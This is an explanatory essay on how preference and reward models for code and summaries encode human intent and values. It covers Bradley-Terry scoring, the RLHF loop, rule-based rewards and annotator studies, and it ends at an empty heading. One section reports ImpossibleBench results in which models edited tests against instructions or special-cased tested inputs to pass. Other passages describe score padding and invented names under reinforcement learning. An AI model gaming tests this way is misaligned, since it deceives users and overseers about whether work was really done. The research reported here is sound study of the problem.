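# Preference models for code and summaries: what they capture of human intent and which values they carry

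## What a preference model is and what it is meant to stand for

A preference model is a program that reads a request and a language model's output, then returns a single number meant to predict how much people prefer that output to others for the same request. Developers use these numbers to train a language model, which the literature calls the policy, to produce higher-scoring outputs. Many papers call the scoring program a reward model because its number serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it became famous when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT.

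Summarising text was one of the method's early successes. Code is a more awkward case because we can judge only part of a program's quality by running it.

### Why nobody writes the objective down

Training needs an objective, a rule that assigns a number to an output. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment as the problem of specifying an objective that represents what the designers intended. This is easy for some tasks, such as solving an arithmetic problem or writing a function that sorts a list, because the output is either correct or incorrect.

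It is hard to write a program that measures how good a summary is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys a post to someone who can read only the summary. But a faithful sentence may share no words with the original, and which parts of the original matter depends on the reader. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote, and the OpenAI team called it a rough proxy. Training a model to imitate human summaries is also flawed, because the objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly worse synonym. The team's definition also leaves open how much coverage a reader should give up for a shorter text. They called that trade-off "an arbitrary decision" and acknowledged that it was their own, defining the task as producing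 summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments".

With code, tests do some of the work. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, counts a passing test among the cases where there is such a thing as correct, and says that developers reach for preferences when there is no right answer. Labs now train models directly on test results wherever they can. But two programs can pass the same tests and a reviewer may still accept only one of them, because the other has cryptic names, or handles errors that cannot occur, or will defeat whoever has to change it next year. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give a general reason why such qualities resist measurement. To decide whether an action is helpful, one has to estimate what the other person is trying to do and then judge whether the action served it. "Readable" looks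 like the same kind of word. (Readable to whom?)

Lambert observes that it is far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. Developers therefore show a person, called the annotator, two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. The two outputs and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. From many thousands of these pairs, the developers fit a function that scores the preferred outputs higher than the rejected ones. This function is the preference model. A preferred output can still be bad, because the choice records only that the annotator judged it better than the alternative. Both summaries may misreport the original post, or both programs may crash.

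### Intent, preference and value

What does the number stand for, then? Papers on RLHF speak of human intent, human preferences and human values almost interchangeably, and these are different things. Intent is what this person wants done now. A preference is which of two outputs someone picks. A value is a standing judgement about what matters, such as brevity over completeness or safety over speed, and a person carries it from one task to the next. (In reinforcement learning "value" also means an estimate of future reward, and Lambert notes that both senses turn up in the same papers without warning.)

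Suppose a developer asks for a script to remove duplicate customers from a database before a migration this evening. The intent is to have one record per customer by tonight without deleting any real customers. One output is nine lines long and deletes the duplicates at once. The other is sixty lines long and copies the table, lists the records it would delete and waits for confirmation. The developer is in a hurry and prefers the nine lines. Asked next week what matters in code that touches customer data, the same developer may well say that safety matters more than speed. The short script may not serve the intent either. If it recognises duplicates by email address, and a married couple shares one, it deletes a customer. The preference pair contains none of this, only the two scripts and the fact that the developer chose the short one.

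Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. The pair will cycle to the beach, it will be too cool to swim, and he wants tips on what to bring and do. His own summary mentions a "First date after 3 years in a relationship", the beach and his terror, and asks for advice. The summary from the model trained on human feedback includes the first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips, his nerves and even a thank-you. Suppose an annotator picks the model's version. The annotator may value completeness, or may value brevity above nearly everything and have rejected the poster's version only because it misleads, since the post says he had a girlfriend for three years but never actually dated. The recorded choice is the same in both cases. The poster clearly wants strangers to answer, and his own version might have brought him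 more replies because it says he is "terrified".

A comparison is indirect evidence of intent and value. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) list what it leaves out: the annotator's reasons, the strength of the preference, and any distinction between personal taste and a view of the public good. They point out that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a passing liking as the same kind of signal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it only orders two options and does not contain the reasons and values from which people construct that ordering. The loss matters because developers apply a preference model to outputs that no annotator has seen. From the database example, one could infer that short scripts are better or that confirmation steps are a nuisance, but the developer would endorse neither as a rule for the next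 job. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that training on a snapshot of preferences can also misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments if those preferences change.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers what a system could aim at, including alternatives to preferences, and finds problems with each candidate. A system that follows instructions literally can produce results the person did not want, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour, include choices that hurt the chooser, and they provide no information about situations people rarely meet. No one can observe what a person would want if fully informed and rational. A person's interests leave out what that person owes to others. Gabriel favours values, in the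 form of principles that can combine the other aims, but then has to ask whose values to use and who decides.

Developers know that they want much more from a model than a click records. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and should reflect care for people's deep interests and intentions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject learned rewards, but not for narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to weigh their values against each other on one scale. Summarising a Reddit post in under fifty words is plausibly such a task, though writing whatever code anybody asks for is much less likely to be.

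### The Bradley-Terry formula

Going from picks to a scale takes a statistical model, and the standard choice is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every output a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be p_A / (p_A + p_B). Then write each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

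P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With equal scores, the chance that A is preferred to B is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Fitting a preference model means using the formula to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

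*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to people's choices between short video clips of a program's behaviour. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. One is that a single scale orders everything. If A stands 1 point above B, and B stands 1 point above C, then A stands 2 points above C, so two results of 73% commit the model to a third of 88%. Should people in fact split evenly between A and C, no set of scores will fit all three comparisons. The scale must also be the same for everybody, because the formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose 73 annotators in a hundred always want the nine-line script and 27 always want the careful one. The formula gives the same gap of 1 as it would for a hundred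 identical people who each waver, and pick the short script 73% of the time. (What happens to the 27 depends on how developers merge people who disagree.)

Survey answers provide decent evidence against a common scale. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness, requested by 49%, was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, so a person who left out a value may still hold it, and two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately. These limitations cast more doubt on the percentages than on the conflicting meanings of "truthful".

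The other assumption is that choices depart from the scores only through random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place the formula in a wider family, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice rises with the exponential of its utility and a "rationality parameter" runs from 0 (random picking) to infinity (always the best option). Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but human errors are often systematic. People's answers shift with how a question frames the options and with whatever number or example they saw first. When most annotators share such a bias, it becomes part of the score. Some outputs are also harder to judge than others, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that common practice keeps the score and drops this variation; a learned variance term could restore some of it.

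Both assumptions presuppose that any two outputs can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes face options that are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equal. The 2017 experiment with video clips let people mark a pair as incomparable, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data. They counted a tie as half a win for each side. Leaving out incomparable pairs was reasonable, but it removes the very cases in which someone's values conflict most sharply.

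In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a preference model doesn't have to use the Bradley-Terry formula, because it only needs to put outputs in the right order. They propose an alternative that works with ordinary classifiers and compare it with Bradley-Terry across more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. Order is enough when a program only picks the best of several candidates, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

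### The training loop

The method of Stiennon and colleagues is still the basic one. They began with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, sampled summaries from it and from other sources, and had annotators choose between pairs. They fitted a preference model to these choices. Then the policy, which started as a copy of the imitation model, wrote summaries of further posts, the preference model scored each finished summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The policy is trained to maximise the score r minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model: R = r − β log(π / π_start), where π is the probability that the policy now gives to the summary and π_start is the probability that the starting model gave it. If β is 0.1 and a summary has become ten times as probable, the penalty is 0.1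 × 2.3, or 0.23 points, and the change is worthwhile only if the summary scores at least that much better. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the preference model has data. A small β lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise the score, at the risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new outputs and repeat the process. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut since 2023, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model.

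### Where the designer chooses

Little of this follows from the mathematics alone. Somebody has to decide:

- whose judgement sets the standard, which may be that of users, of hired annotators or, as with the Reddit summaries, of the researchers themselves;
- what the task permits, since a cap of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) settles much of the question of brevity against coverage before anyone compares anything;
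- which outputs annotators see side by side, and how much they know about the person who made the request;
- which answers they may give: Lambert describes a five-point scale that allows a tie and an eight-point scale that forces a direction, and training commonly keeps only which output won;
- which formula and which base model (the language model from which the preference model is made) turn the answers into scores, and what becomes of disagreement on the way;
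- how large β is, and when to stop.

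## Scores written by hand: style rules, compilers, fact matching and tests

The simplest preference models need no annotators. A developer writes a rule, such as "the code must compile", and a program applies it to every output and returns a number. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) calls such yes-or-no rules "binary preferences". Its alignment goals include code that compiles and summaries that agree with their sources. It also describes preferences that no score for a single output can express, such as wanting half the people a model writes about to be women.

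Such a rule can be called a preference, but it is one the developer has attributed to everyone else.

### Does it compile?

In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues had a small language model complete Python functions from their first line, which contains the name and arguments. A function scored 1 if it compiled and 0 if it did not. Before training, about 40% of the functions compiled.

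This check covers only syntax, because Python does not run a function's body when it reads the definition. The score therefore captures hardly any human intent. A function called "average" that returns the largest number in a list scores 1, and so does a function that deletes the user's files. The rule also involves hardly any value judgement, because it applies Python's grammar, which nobody disputes.

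Even with so plain a rule, the training method matters. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, with the rule as the only reward, the model learned to write shorter functions, which leave less room for mistakes. When the team added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, they got simple functions full of repetition. Their own method instead trains the model towards a fixed target:

P(x) ∝ a(x) · b(x)

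Here a(x) is the probability that the original model writes the function x, and b(x) is 1 if x satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the original model writes one of three functions, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first does not compile. The target drops that one and rescales the others to 60% and 40%, which keeps their ratio the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the maximum reward to a model that writes the same compiling function every time. With the new method, about 65% of functions compiled, and their length and complexity stayed close to those of the original model's functions.

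### Counting style violations

Code that compiles can still be unpleasant to read. Python's style guide, PEP 8, dates from 2001 and has three authors, including Guido van Rossum, the language's creator. It has rules on topics such as spacing, naming and line length, and a free tool called pycodestyle reports violations of many of them. In a second experiment on the same functions, Korbak and colleagues gave a score of 1 only to functions with no violations. The original model had averaged four violations per function.

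Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, turned the tool's count into a finer score. The reward for a line of code is

R = −(number of PEP 8 violations) / (number of characters)

A language model shown poor code tends to continue with more poor code, even when the user wants good code, so the researchers used compliance with PEP 8 as a proxy for what the user wants. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub, and compared ordinary imitation with five ways of using the score. One of these, filtering, discards the least compliant files. Another, conditional training, puts a marker before each line to show whether it is free of violations. When the trained model writes code, developers start it with the "good" marker, so the model can learn from untidy code without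 reproducing it.

Filtering reduced violations most, followed by conditional training. But the models became worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems with tests for checking the answers, ordinary imitation did better than all five methods when each model had ten attempts at a problem. With 100 attempts, only filtering caught up. Conditional training had not lowered performance on a language test when the training score penalised offensive text or personal information, so the loss seems to be particular to code.

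It is unclear how much this matters today, because the 2023 result came from tiny models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, reports that HumanEval success rates have risen from single digits to over 95%. The 2023 result is good evidence of a drawback in weak models, but it provides little evidence about strong ones.

Whatever the size of the model, the formula can reward needless comments. Suppose a function of 60 characters has one violation, a missing space after a comma. It scores −1/60, or −0.017. Adding 180 characters of correctly formatted comments that repeat what the code does improves the score to −1/240, or −0.004, even though the missing space is still there and the user has more to read.

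The benefit of padding code depends on how training uses the score. Conditional training only distinguished lines with violations from lines without them, so padding a line gains nothing. Filtering averaged the score over a file's lines, so adding clean filler helps an untidy file stay in the data. A third method multiplied each line's influence by exp(R/10), which reduces the influence of a line scoring −0.017 by less than 0.2%, and it barely changed the model's style. The all-or-nothing rule in the earlier experiment favours shorter functions, because they have fewer places for a violation. So "follow PEP 8" can favour long or short code depending on how it is scored and used, and neither preference came from a user.

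PEP 8 sets out conventions for Python's own standard library, and a project's own style guide takes precedence over it. The score is less flexible because pycodestyle, by default, flags every line longer than 79 characters. A developer whose team allows 100 would lose points for doing what colleagues expect.

### Matching names in summaries

For summaries, Korbak and colleagues used a rule meant to catch invented facts. They trained a small model to summarise news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and a summary x of a story c scored 1 if it met two conditions:

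|NER(x)| ≥ 4 and NER(x) ⊆ NER(c)

NER(x) is the set of names that a standard named entity recognition (NER) tool finds in x. The summary must contain at least four names, and all of them must also occur in the story. The tool looked for people, organisations, places, buildings, events, and national, religious or political groups. The team left out dates, times and numbers because writers express them in too many different ways.

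Suppose a story reports that Maria Lopez sued Northgate Bank in Denver, Colorado, over a loss of $4,000. The summary "Northgate Bank sued Maria Lopez in Denver, Colorado, over a loss of $4 million" gets both the plaintiff and the amount wrong, but it scores 1 because it has four names, all from the story. "Maria Lopez sued Northgate Bank over a $4,000 loss" is correct but scores 0 because it has only two names.

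Without the minimum of four names, a summary with no names would always pass. But the minimum also builds in the assumption that a good summary names plenty of people and places, which suits news and not much else. A Reddit post about a first date at an unnamed beach may not contain four names, and then every faithful summary of it scores 0.

The team's own training method produced summaries with more names, and a larger share of those names came from the source. Ordinary reinforcement learning filled the summaries with names, but many were irrelevant or invented, and the share that came from the source did not rise. It failed in a similar way in a translation experiment, where the rule required a digit for every number word in the original. The model learned to satisfy the rule by adding strings of digits, which ruined the translations.

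### ROUGE

ROUGE, which measures the word overlap between a summary and a human-written reference, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. Dividing the overlap by the length of the reference shows how much of the reference the summary covers. This score alone would favour summaries that include everything, so the usual score also divides the overlap by the length of the summary and combines the two results.

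If the reference is "The council rejected the new stadium", the false summary "The council approved the new stadium" scores 0.83 for word overlap because it shares five of the six words. "Councillors voted down plans for an arena" is true but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Such errors matter more when ROUGE is the reward than when researchers use it to compare whole systems, where many of them average out over thousands of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues selected the Reddit summary with the highest ROUGE score from larger and larger batches. People's ratings of the selected summaries peaked sooner and at a lower level than when the researchers selected with their learned preference model.

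ROUGE rewards summaries that follow the reference writer's conventions, including what that writer chose to leave out. The entity experiment is a small example. Training on the entity rule raised ROUGE-L, although it never used the references. Korbak and colleagues think this happened because the original model mentioned fewer correct names than the reference writers did.

### Unit tests

For code, the main rule is now the unit test, a short program that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For larger tasks, developers take a problem report from a public software project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and have a model write a patch. Epoch AI describes two sets of tests that grade the patch. Tests in the first set failed before the patch and must now pass, while those in the second already passed and must still pass, to show that the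 patch hasn't broken what they cover. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that training on such tasks needs no human judgement, which makes it easy to scale up.

Tests verify much more than a compiler does. A function named "average" that returns the largest number can compile, but it fails a test that checks its result for 1, 2 and 3. But a test covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. A login function can pass every test and still let an attacker in. Ordinary tests also don't measure whether the next programmer will understand the code.

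METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured part of this gap using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. Some were verbose or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

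METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the patch after review. Better prompting might also remove many of the complaints about quality, and the newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025. The result is better evidence about tests than about models, because it shows how much maintainers require beyond passing tests.

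Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the request never mentions, so they reject correct programs. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. According to OpenAI, the over-strict tests arose because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. A model trained on such tests learns one contributor's choices as if the user had asked for them. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% come from broken tasks.

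### Passing without doing the task

A reward for passing tests doesn't depend on how the model passes them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass by going against the request. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a test might require a function for recognising prime numbers to reject 7. They told the models to put the instructions first, so a model could pass only by disobeying them.

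GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered repository tasks, but only 2.9% of the altered short exercises. Some models edited the tests after being told not to, and some wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case. On short exercises with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. One of the loose prompts asked the model to pass all the tests, which arguably excuses the cheating, but the rate was still above 85% without that phrase.

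Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting the model flag a task for human review cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory repository tasks from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Those models are now more than a year old, but in November 2026 Gui found that newer ones still often try to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

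### Five rules compared

Since tests are slow to run and easy to fail, developers have looked for other rules to train on. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- format: 1 if a program can extract any code from the answer;
- syntax: 1 if the code parses;
- similarity: how closely the code resembles a reference solution in its wording and structure, which makes it a relative of ROUGE;
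- static checking: the score out of ten from Pylint, a tool that looks for errors and poor style without running the code;
- execution: the share of unit tests that the code passes.

Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right like most language models. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over many passes. All four trained on the same 1,438 hard problems. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that each model solved at the first attempt after this training.

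| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 88.4 | 84.8 | 65.2 | 70.1 |
| Format | 88.4 | 84.1 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Syntax | 89.6 | 84.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Similarity | 86.6 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
| Static checking | 85.4 | 85.4 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Execution | 91.5 | 84.8 | 59.1 | 68.3 |

Most of these differences are small. The execution reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score by five problems out of 164, Seed-Coder's scores all fall within two problems of each other, and each figure comes from a single training run. DiffuCoder's loss of 26 problems under the syntax reward is harder to attribute to chance. The similarity reward gave DiffuCoder its best result here but nearly halved its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems.

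Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is the more reliable default because it beat execution on three of the four models. This slightly overstates its advantage, since the two were almost level on Seed-Coder, and execution did better on two of the five benchmarks on Dream-Coder. The time saving is clearer, since running the tests roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models. Adding rewards together was risky. Format plus execution lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score to 47.6%, while introducing four rewards one after another left it at 64.6%, close to where it began.

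The results also bear on whether style rules make models worse at programming, as they appeared to in 2023. Evidently they don't always. After training on the Pylint score, Qwen2.5-Coder solved fewer HumanEval problems but more on another benchmark, and Dream-Coder improved on both. The Pylint score doesn't measure style alone, though, because Pylint also reports real faults such as undefined names. Its developers chose to count an error five times as heavily as a breach of convention in the default formula. The formula also divides by the number of statements, so padding raises the score here too. One breach of convention in ten statements scores 9 out of 10, and one in twenty scores 9.5.

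All five benchmarks in the study consist of tests, so the Pylint reward got credit only when it led to more passes. Nobody checked whether the code had become easier to read. The team acknowledge that a ranking by readability or ease of maintenance could differ.

### The case for rules

Rules are cheaper than human judgement because a style checker can score millions of lines without annotators. They are also more repeatable. The same code gets the same score every time, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

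Rules are also open to inspection and easy to correct. Anyone can read the entity rule and notice that it ignores numbers, and OpenAI's reviewers could compare a test with the request and find the detail missing from the request. Learned models of code quality cannot be inspected this way, because their standards are spread over millions of numerical weights. A team that allows lines of 100 characters can change one setting in pycodestyle, while a learned model would probably need new comparisons.

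These advantages are greatest when the rule checks for something almost every user needs, and when developers treat it as a condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. Parsing suits this use because code that doesn't parse is useless, and code either parses or it doesn't. Ouyang and colleagues used the syntax check this way in their static-checking reward, calculating the Pylint score only for code that parsed.

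## Human comparisons of summaries

No check on a summary is as clear-cut as parsing is for code, so researchers turned early to learning a score from people's choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news stories. An annotator saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. To fit the preference model, the team extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

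P(annotator picks summary i) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

If all four summaries have the same score, each has a 25% chance of being chosen. Raising one summary's score by 1 point raises its chance to 48%. The team kept collecting choices during training, up to 60,000 for each kind of text, so that annotators were always judging the policy's recent output.

### Why the first summarisers copied

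Annotators preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news stories. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for posts and 98% of the time for news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. A program that just copies the first three sentences did slightly better with the annotators than the model did.

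The instructions partly explain this. Annotators were to look for summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to mark down summaries for information that wasn't in the source. The instructions didn't discourage copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying model's post summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

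Accuracy alone does not explain why copied sentences beat summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copying, which is quick, and they reported a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what annotators evaluated. The agreement rates fit this suspicion. Given four summaries of a post, two researchers picked the same one 61% of the time and two annotators did so 46% of the time, but a researcher and an annotator agreed only 38% of the time. The annotators may therefore have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. This evidence is thin, since the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points and appears as 46% in the paper's main text.

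A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, found a better defence of the annotators. Their newly hired annotators also preferred the first three sentences of a news story to the human-written summary. The team read 143 of these judgements and found 20 in which the annotator strongly preferred the copied sentences. Of the 20 human summaries that lost, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, and journalists had often written them for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. Decent highlights looked like bad summaries without the headline, so the annotators judged sensibly given what they were shown.

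The 2019 annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary for 97% of posts, whereas the 2020 annotators rated copied opening sentences poorly. The posters' summaries were better in 2020 because the team had removed the shortest and crudest of them, but a reversal this large still suggests that how researchers train annotators matters a great deal.

### Who decided what a good summary is

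For the 2020 project, the team collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them. They began with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169. They chose forums that the general public can understand, dropped long posts and posts about subjects such as suicide, and required the poster's own summary to have between 24 and 48 tokens. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships.

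The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The qualities had no fixed weights, and annotators were supposed to learn the trade-offs "through practice and feedback". The researchers provided the feedback.

One pair of summaries shows how much the preferred choice depends on whether essence or accuracy ranks first. In the original post, a bride-to-be is anxious about shopping for wedding dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party. The first summary mentions both problems but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses. The second is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and giving offence, omitting most of the post. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. Instructions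 that put essence above accuracy favour the first summary, but a newspaper editor might well put accuracy first.

The annotators came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies. In a paid trial, they compared some of their choices with the researchers' and read the researchers' reasons. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Annotators could raise difficult cases in a chat room or during office hours, and the researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them by video call. Of the 21 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was 60 or older.

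On one set of pairs, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two figures is within the margin of error. The figures show that the researchers had taught the annotators their standard, but they are weak evidence that the standard was right, because the researchers had selected and coached the annotators for agreement.

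When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Most training pairs were labelled by a single annotator, without discussion. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues generally chose to collect more pairs instead of more reliable ones. They acknowledge that researchers should probably not set the standard for tasks on which people disagree more deeply, and that members of affected groups should help define good behaviour, though they did not ask the posters in this study which summary they would have used.

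### What the preference model learned

The researchers trained the final preference model on about 65,000 pairs of summaries. By their count, about 44% of the pairs compared the poster's summary with one from a model. The rest compared two model-written summaries, often from the same model. They chose the sources without a systematic plan, going by what seemed best at the time. Their choices matter because a preference model can learn only from differences that its pairs contain.

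The larger of the two main preference models predicted an annotator's choice between summaries about as well as another annotator could. It agreed with an annotator on 71% of pairs from a small imitation model, while two annotators agreed with each other on 69%. On harder pairs, where both summaries came from the policy trained with human feedback, the figures were 62% and 60%.

The preference model also detected errors that the entity rule misses. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, which leaves the names unchanged, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When annotators made small improvements to summaries, the model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and other annotators chose it 84% of the time.

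Another test used summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to these summaries makes them worse, because the instructions called for summaries that serve the purpose of the post. The smaller preference model scored the worse version higher about two times in three, and the larger one did so about one time in four. So many of the training posts ask for advice about relationships that the models had apparently learned to reward a request for advice even where the poster had made none.

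### Did annotators just like longer summaries?

Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for an imitation model ten times its size and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback. However, the policies trained with feedback also wrote longer summaries, so annotators might simply have been rewarding length.

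To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to the comparisons:

log-odds that A beats B = q_A − q_B + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Here each source of summaries has its own value of q, and c measures how much extra length helps. When the two summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, so the q values alone give the expected win rate. With length controlled for, the larger policy's win rate fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over an imitation model of the same size.

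The correction may even be too harsh, because a longer summary can win by including something the reader needs, and the formula counts that benefit as an effect of length. When annotators rated qualities separately, the trained policies improved most on coverage. However, the formula assumes that extra words help equally whichever model writes them.

Length also predicts individual choices poorly. When two summaries came from the same imitation model, annotators chose the longer one only 54% to 57% of the time. The preference model favoured longer summaries more than the annotators did. When an improvement made a summary shorter, annotators chose the improved version 76% of the time, but the preference model scored it higher only 63% of the time (66% in the paper's appendix).

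These findings apply to summaries of a few dozen words, where ten more words take only a few seconds to read. They provide little evidence about how people would choose between one paragraph and a full page.

*Make The Most of Prior Data* (Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues, 2022) included training pairs in which the longer of two machine-written summaries always wins, citing earlier evidence that people find longer summaries clearer and more informative. Its experiments also simulated the human with a program that usually chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score. A preference model trained this way favours length because its designers chose that rule, whether or not the eventual readers prefer longer summaries.

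### Training until the summaries got worse

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could train a policy to raise its score. Using an earlier version of the preference model, they trained several policies with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, and annotators compared the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, annotators liked the summaries less than the preference model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

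The team measured drift as the average of log(π / π_start), the quantity in the training penalty. The larger of their final policies had a drift of 14, and the smaller had a drift of 18. At a drift of 250, the summaries were barely English. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a profane plea for help.

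Its other summaries followed a similar pattern, whether the post was about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend. In them, somebody is stubborn or unreasonable, and the poster, who has often tried to compromise, begs for change. The researchers noted that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. They seemed to exaggerate what annotators had rewarded in posts about relationships, with as much detail as possible and a request for advice at the end.

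The score kept rising even as the summaries got worse, so the team needed new human judgements to find out where training had stopped helping. A developer who skips that step can't detect the decline from the score.

### Pairs that split the annotators

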